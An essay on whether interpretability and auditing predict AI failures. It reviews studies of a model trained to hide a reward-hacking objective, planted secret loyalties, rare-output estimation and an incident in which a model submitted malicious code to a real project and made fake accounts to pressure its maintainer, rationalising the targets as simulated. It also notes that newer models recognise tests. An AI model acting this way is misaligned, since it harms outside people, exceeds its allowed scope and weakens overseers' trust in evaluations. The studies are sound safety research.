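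But explanations that are equally useful for the hospital's current patients may not be equally useful for other patients. If one explanation is that the network relies on signs of infection and the other is that it relies on the culture order, at most one can be right at a hospital that orders cultures routinely.

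## Whether internal analysis predicts failures before they are seen

The two explanations of the sepsis network lead to different forecasts for a hospital that orders cultures routinely. The network will overestimate the risk for many uninfected patients there if it relies on the culture order, but not if it relies on signs of infection. Predicting what a model will do with inputs nobody has tried is the strictest practical test of an explanation, and researchers can apply it here by writing down their forecast before running the network on any of those patients.

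The explanation also has to predict failures better than behavioural testing, which means running the network and looking only at its outputs, does with the same amount of work. Suppose one team spends 100 hours studying the network's internal values and another spends 100 hours running it on unusual records. Each team then names 50 new kinds of patient for whom it expects the network to forecast badly. If the network fails on 20 of the internal team's choices and 30 of the behavioural team's, the hospital should have spent all 200 hours on unusual records, unless the 20 include dangerous failures that nobody would otherwise have found.

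### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explanations could help evaluate models if they were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An explanation is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism on every run and the finding still holds when the inputs change. It is predictive if it specifies what the model will do in untested conditions.

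The main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" must be masculine or feminine. In this hypothetical case, every doctor in the training data is a man, every man is a doctor, and one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron could be responding to doctors or to men, and both interpretations fit all the training data. Testing the model on a male nurse would distinguish them, because the neuron should activate for him only if it responds to men. The difference matters because a neuron that responds to doctors would mean that the model infers gender from profession.

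Lee and colleagues also describe two cases in which explanations helped people improve a model, though neither involved predicting a failure that nobody had seen. Experts improved a concept-bottleneck model's predictions of knee arthritis by correcting its intermediate predictions about X-rays. In a project called Sieve, developers used sparse autoencoders to find a language model's features related to regular expressions (patterns for searching text), then adjusted those features to improve the code the model wrote.

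Other explanations failed when the data changed. Using chat conversations, researchers identified a feature that seemed to control when a language model refuses requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. Adjusting a feature can also work on some inputs but do nothing or cause side effects on others.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and find that none meets all three standards. They rate concept-bottleneck models as falsifiable but not predictive, and probes as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable or predictive. Sparse autoencoders fail the reproducibility standard. Attention patterns, which show how much weight a language model gives to each part of its input, fail all three. This last rating is hard to reconcile with an experiment that used attention patterns to forecast behaviour.

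### Forecasting which rule a network has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts any string with as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()))". All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind. Strings such as "))((" satisfy only the counting rule, so the researchers tested the networks on 1,000 of these to find out which rule each had learned.

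They based their forecasts on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that assign a weight to each position in the input. They called a position a violation if more parentheses had closed than opened by that point. Using only ordinary strings, they looked for heads whose weights separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. They forecast that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

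Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule. The method missed about a third of the networks that followed the rule, because they had no such head. Li and colleagues also compared this method with two other forecasts, one based on 15 summary statistics of a network's attention and the other based only on training settings, such as the number of layers. The table gives the AUROC of each on held-out networks.

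| Basis of the forecast | Settings seen before | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other networks with the same settings were available, the settings predicted failures better than internal analysis did. For new settings, the settings alone had almost no predictive value, while the internal forecasts kept some of theirs. A developer with a new design is in this second position, though with an AUROC of 0.73, many forecasts would be wrong.

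The method did less well on a language task, in which 79 larger networks turned English statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is "does" in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". A network that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb moves "doesn't" instead. Li and colleagues looked for heads that concentrated on the main auxiliary verb. Their figures imply that forecasts based on these heads were right for about 72% of the networks, compared with about 67% for forecasting that every network would use the correct rule.

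Neither experiment compared the forecasts with behavioural testing that took the same effort, and on the parentheses task behavioural testing would easily have done better. Running a network on a dozen strings like "))((" takes almost no time and usually shows which rule it follows. The researchers had to know the nesting rule to define a violation, and anyone who knows the rule can write the test strings. The attention statistics don't depend on knowing the rule, but to turn them into forecasts the researchers needed 150 networks whose behaviour on the unusual strings they already knew, and a hospital usually has only one model.

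Eighteen of the one-layer networks also followed a rule that the researchers had not planned for. They classified the unusual strings, but not the ordinary ones, by their first symbol alone. Li and colleagues discovered this from the networks' outputs. They suspect that the networks learned the shortcut early in training and later suppressed it only for ordinary strings.

The experiment also showed that a feature can predict behaviour without causing it. Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns by making every head weight all positions equally. Networks whose heads consistently favoured violations then followed the nesting rule less often, as one would expect. But many networks had heads that favoured violations only when the string also ended in a violation. These heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, yet disabling their attention patterns made the networks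 follow it more often.

Disabling attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and unusual strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who ran the ablation only on ordinary strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues treat the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general rule, and it did not occur in the language task. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that features that affected a model's behaviour predicted its errors on unfamiliar data better than features that did not.

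### Audits with a planted fault

Researchers can score an audit, like a search for counterexamples, by planting a fault and checking whether people who don't know what it is can find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a study led by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, whether or not the answers were any good. The researchers first trained the language model on documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it went on to exploit others that appeared only in the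 documents.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that had its weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth failed to discover it and could only send the model messages and read its replies. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective.

The result suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show that internal analysis made the difference, because the teams that had the weights also had the training data, which included the documents about reward model errors. A fairer comparison would give one group only the weights and another only the data. It would also include models with no planted fault, because a team that expects a hidden objective may report one that doesn't exist.

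*AuditBench* (2026) allows a larger comparison, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that the model does not disclose when asked. An AI agent audits the models with different sets of tools. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only query it, especially ones that use another model to generate varied prompts. Some tools that produced good evidence when tested alone did not help the agent identify the behaviour. Behaviours taught through documents were easier to find than those taught through examples of the behaviour, so scores on planted faults may be a poor guide to faults that arise by accident.

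Known incidents can test a search for accidental faults in a similar way. Anthropic knew of four cases in which evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The company scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. This search found all four cases again and no others as severe. Four cases are a small test, because a search that misses one in five such cases would still find all four about 41% of the time.

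### Outputs too rare to sample

Internal analysis might have its greatest advantage when failures are too rare to appear in the samples that behavioural testing can collect. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular token (a word or word fragment) when given random text of a specified kind. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of text, including Spanish words and Python code. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each kind of text. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

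Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. If the token never appears in those runs, the zero-failure bound shows only that its probability is below about 1 in 22,000. A token with a probability of one in a million would have only a 6% chance of appearing.

Two of the methods adapted importance sampling by shifting the random text towards tokens that raised the target's score. Both need access to the model's gradients, but they still work by finding inputs that produce the output.

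Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need to find an input that causes the failure. It records the model's final internal values on many inputs, splits each set of values into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. Suppose a token appears when two quantities add up to more than 10. In 1,000 inputs, one quantity reaches 6 three times and the other reaches 5 four times, but never on the same input, and all other values are too low to matter, so sampling finds no cases. Pairing every value of one quantity with every value of the other gives a million combinations, of which 12 exceed 10, so the estimate is 12 in a million. This is right only if the quantities vary independently, because if one is always low when the other is high, the token never appears.

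A simpler internal method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Wu and Hilton judged each method by this loss, where p is the true probability and q the estimate:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, however rare the token is. Both importance sampling methods performed best, followed by the recombination method and then the bell curve method. The bell curve method barely improved on giving every token the same estimate, which was Wu and Hilton's stand-in for ordinary sampling.

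In this comparison, searching for failures predicted their frequency better than extrapolating from internal values. Wu and Hilton still see a role for extrapolation because some searches cannot succeed. If a model scrambled its input with a secure hash function, nobody could find an input that gave a chosen output, but one could easily estimate how often that output occurs by treating the outputs as random.

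The ranking also depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They introduce a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

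They also proposed an internal method based on splitting, which approaches a rare event in stages. For example, a program might keep the tenth of its internal states that come closest to producing the token, make varied copies of them, and repeat. If the copies produce the token after six rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

On Wu and Hilton's models and data, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat both search methods at every model size and matched or beat the recombination method. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, the recombination method did better because its estimates tend to be too high. A company that wants to rule out a catastrophe might prefer that bias, but it would also get more false alarms. The new method draws its states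 from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and where the fit was poor for extreme values, some estimates were far too low.

Both studies concern single tokens from networks with at most four layers. A harmful act by a language model usually takes many tokens, and no formula specifies the text that users will type. Parulekar and Liu describe two approaches that are closer to real use. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer to a fixed question. They alter the model's internal values to make harmful answers common, then correct the estimate for this change. This takes far fewer samples than testing the unaltered model. Jones and colleagues (2025) use only the model's behaviour. They measure how likely each query in a small test is to produce the harmful behaviour, then use the statistics of extreme values to forecast the worst cases among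 many more queries.

### Replaying an incident with changed facts

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

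During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. This suggested that it attacked because it had mistaken real people for simulated ones. That explanation implies that the model would stop if it had clear evidence that the maintainer was real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this forecast by replaying the incident from just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The investigators edited this summary to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They made as many as 16 such edits. In some replays they let Mythos 5 continue while another program simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the internet.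 In others they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four edits to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but with all 16 edits it still attacked in every replay. When the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25. The true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the drop is large enough to show that the summary could influence the model's actions. So the model ignoring the summary altogether can't be why the other edits failed.

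These results refute the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked the facts, but they don't show what it would have done if it had accepted those facts during the task. Despite the edits, it still reasoned in some replays that the maintainer was simulated. Its answers to direct questions came from separate runs, so they may not match whatever guided its actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to finish a task shapes the conclusions. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments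 more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. But a model trained mostly on simulated exercises might also err in this direction because it expected a simulation. The investigators say their evidence about the causes is indirect, since they lacked information about the training.

The replays were simulations, so a model that detected this could attack without harming anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for this reason. They also relied on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect how the models reach their decisions. They did not examine internal activations, so the investigation is a causal experiment on behaviour and not a test of internal analysis.

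To test whether the behaviour was specific to this incident, they ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises whose rules prohibited attacks on outsiders.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason stated for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
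| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but their stated reasons lead to different forecasts. GPT-5.5 usually stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Investigators could test that by removing the obstacles. The forecast for Opus 5.5 is harder to test. Anthropic's newer models recognised alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, much more often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether these models have become safer or better at recognising tests. A new simulated exercise would have the same problem if the models recognised it.
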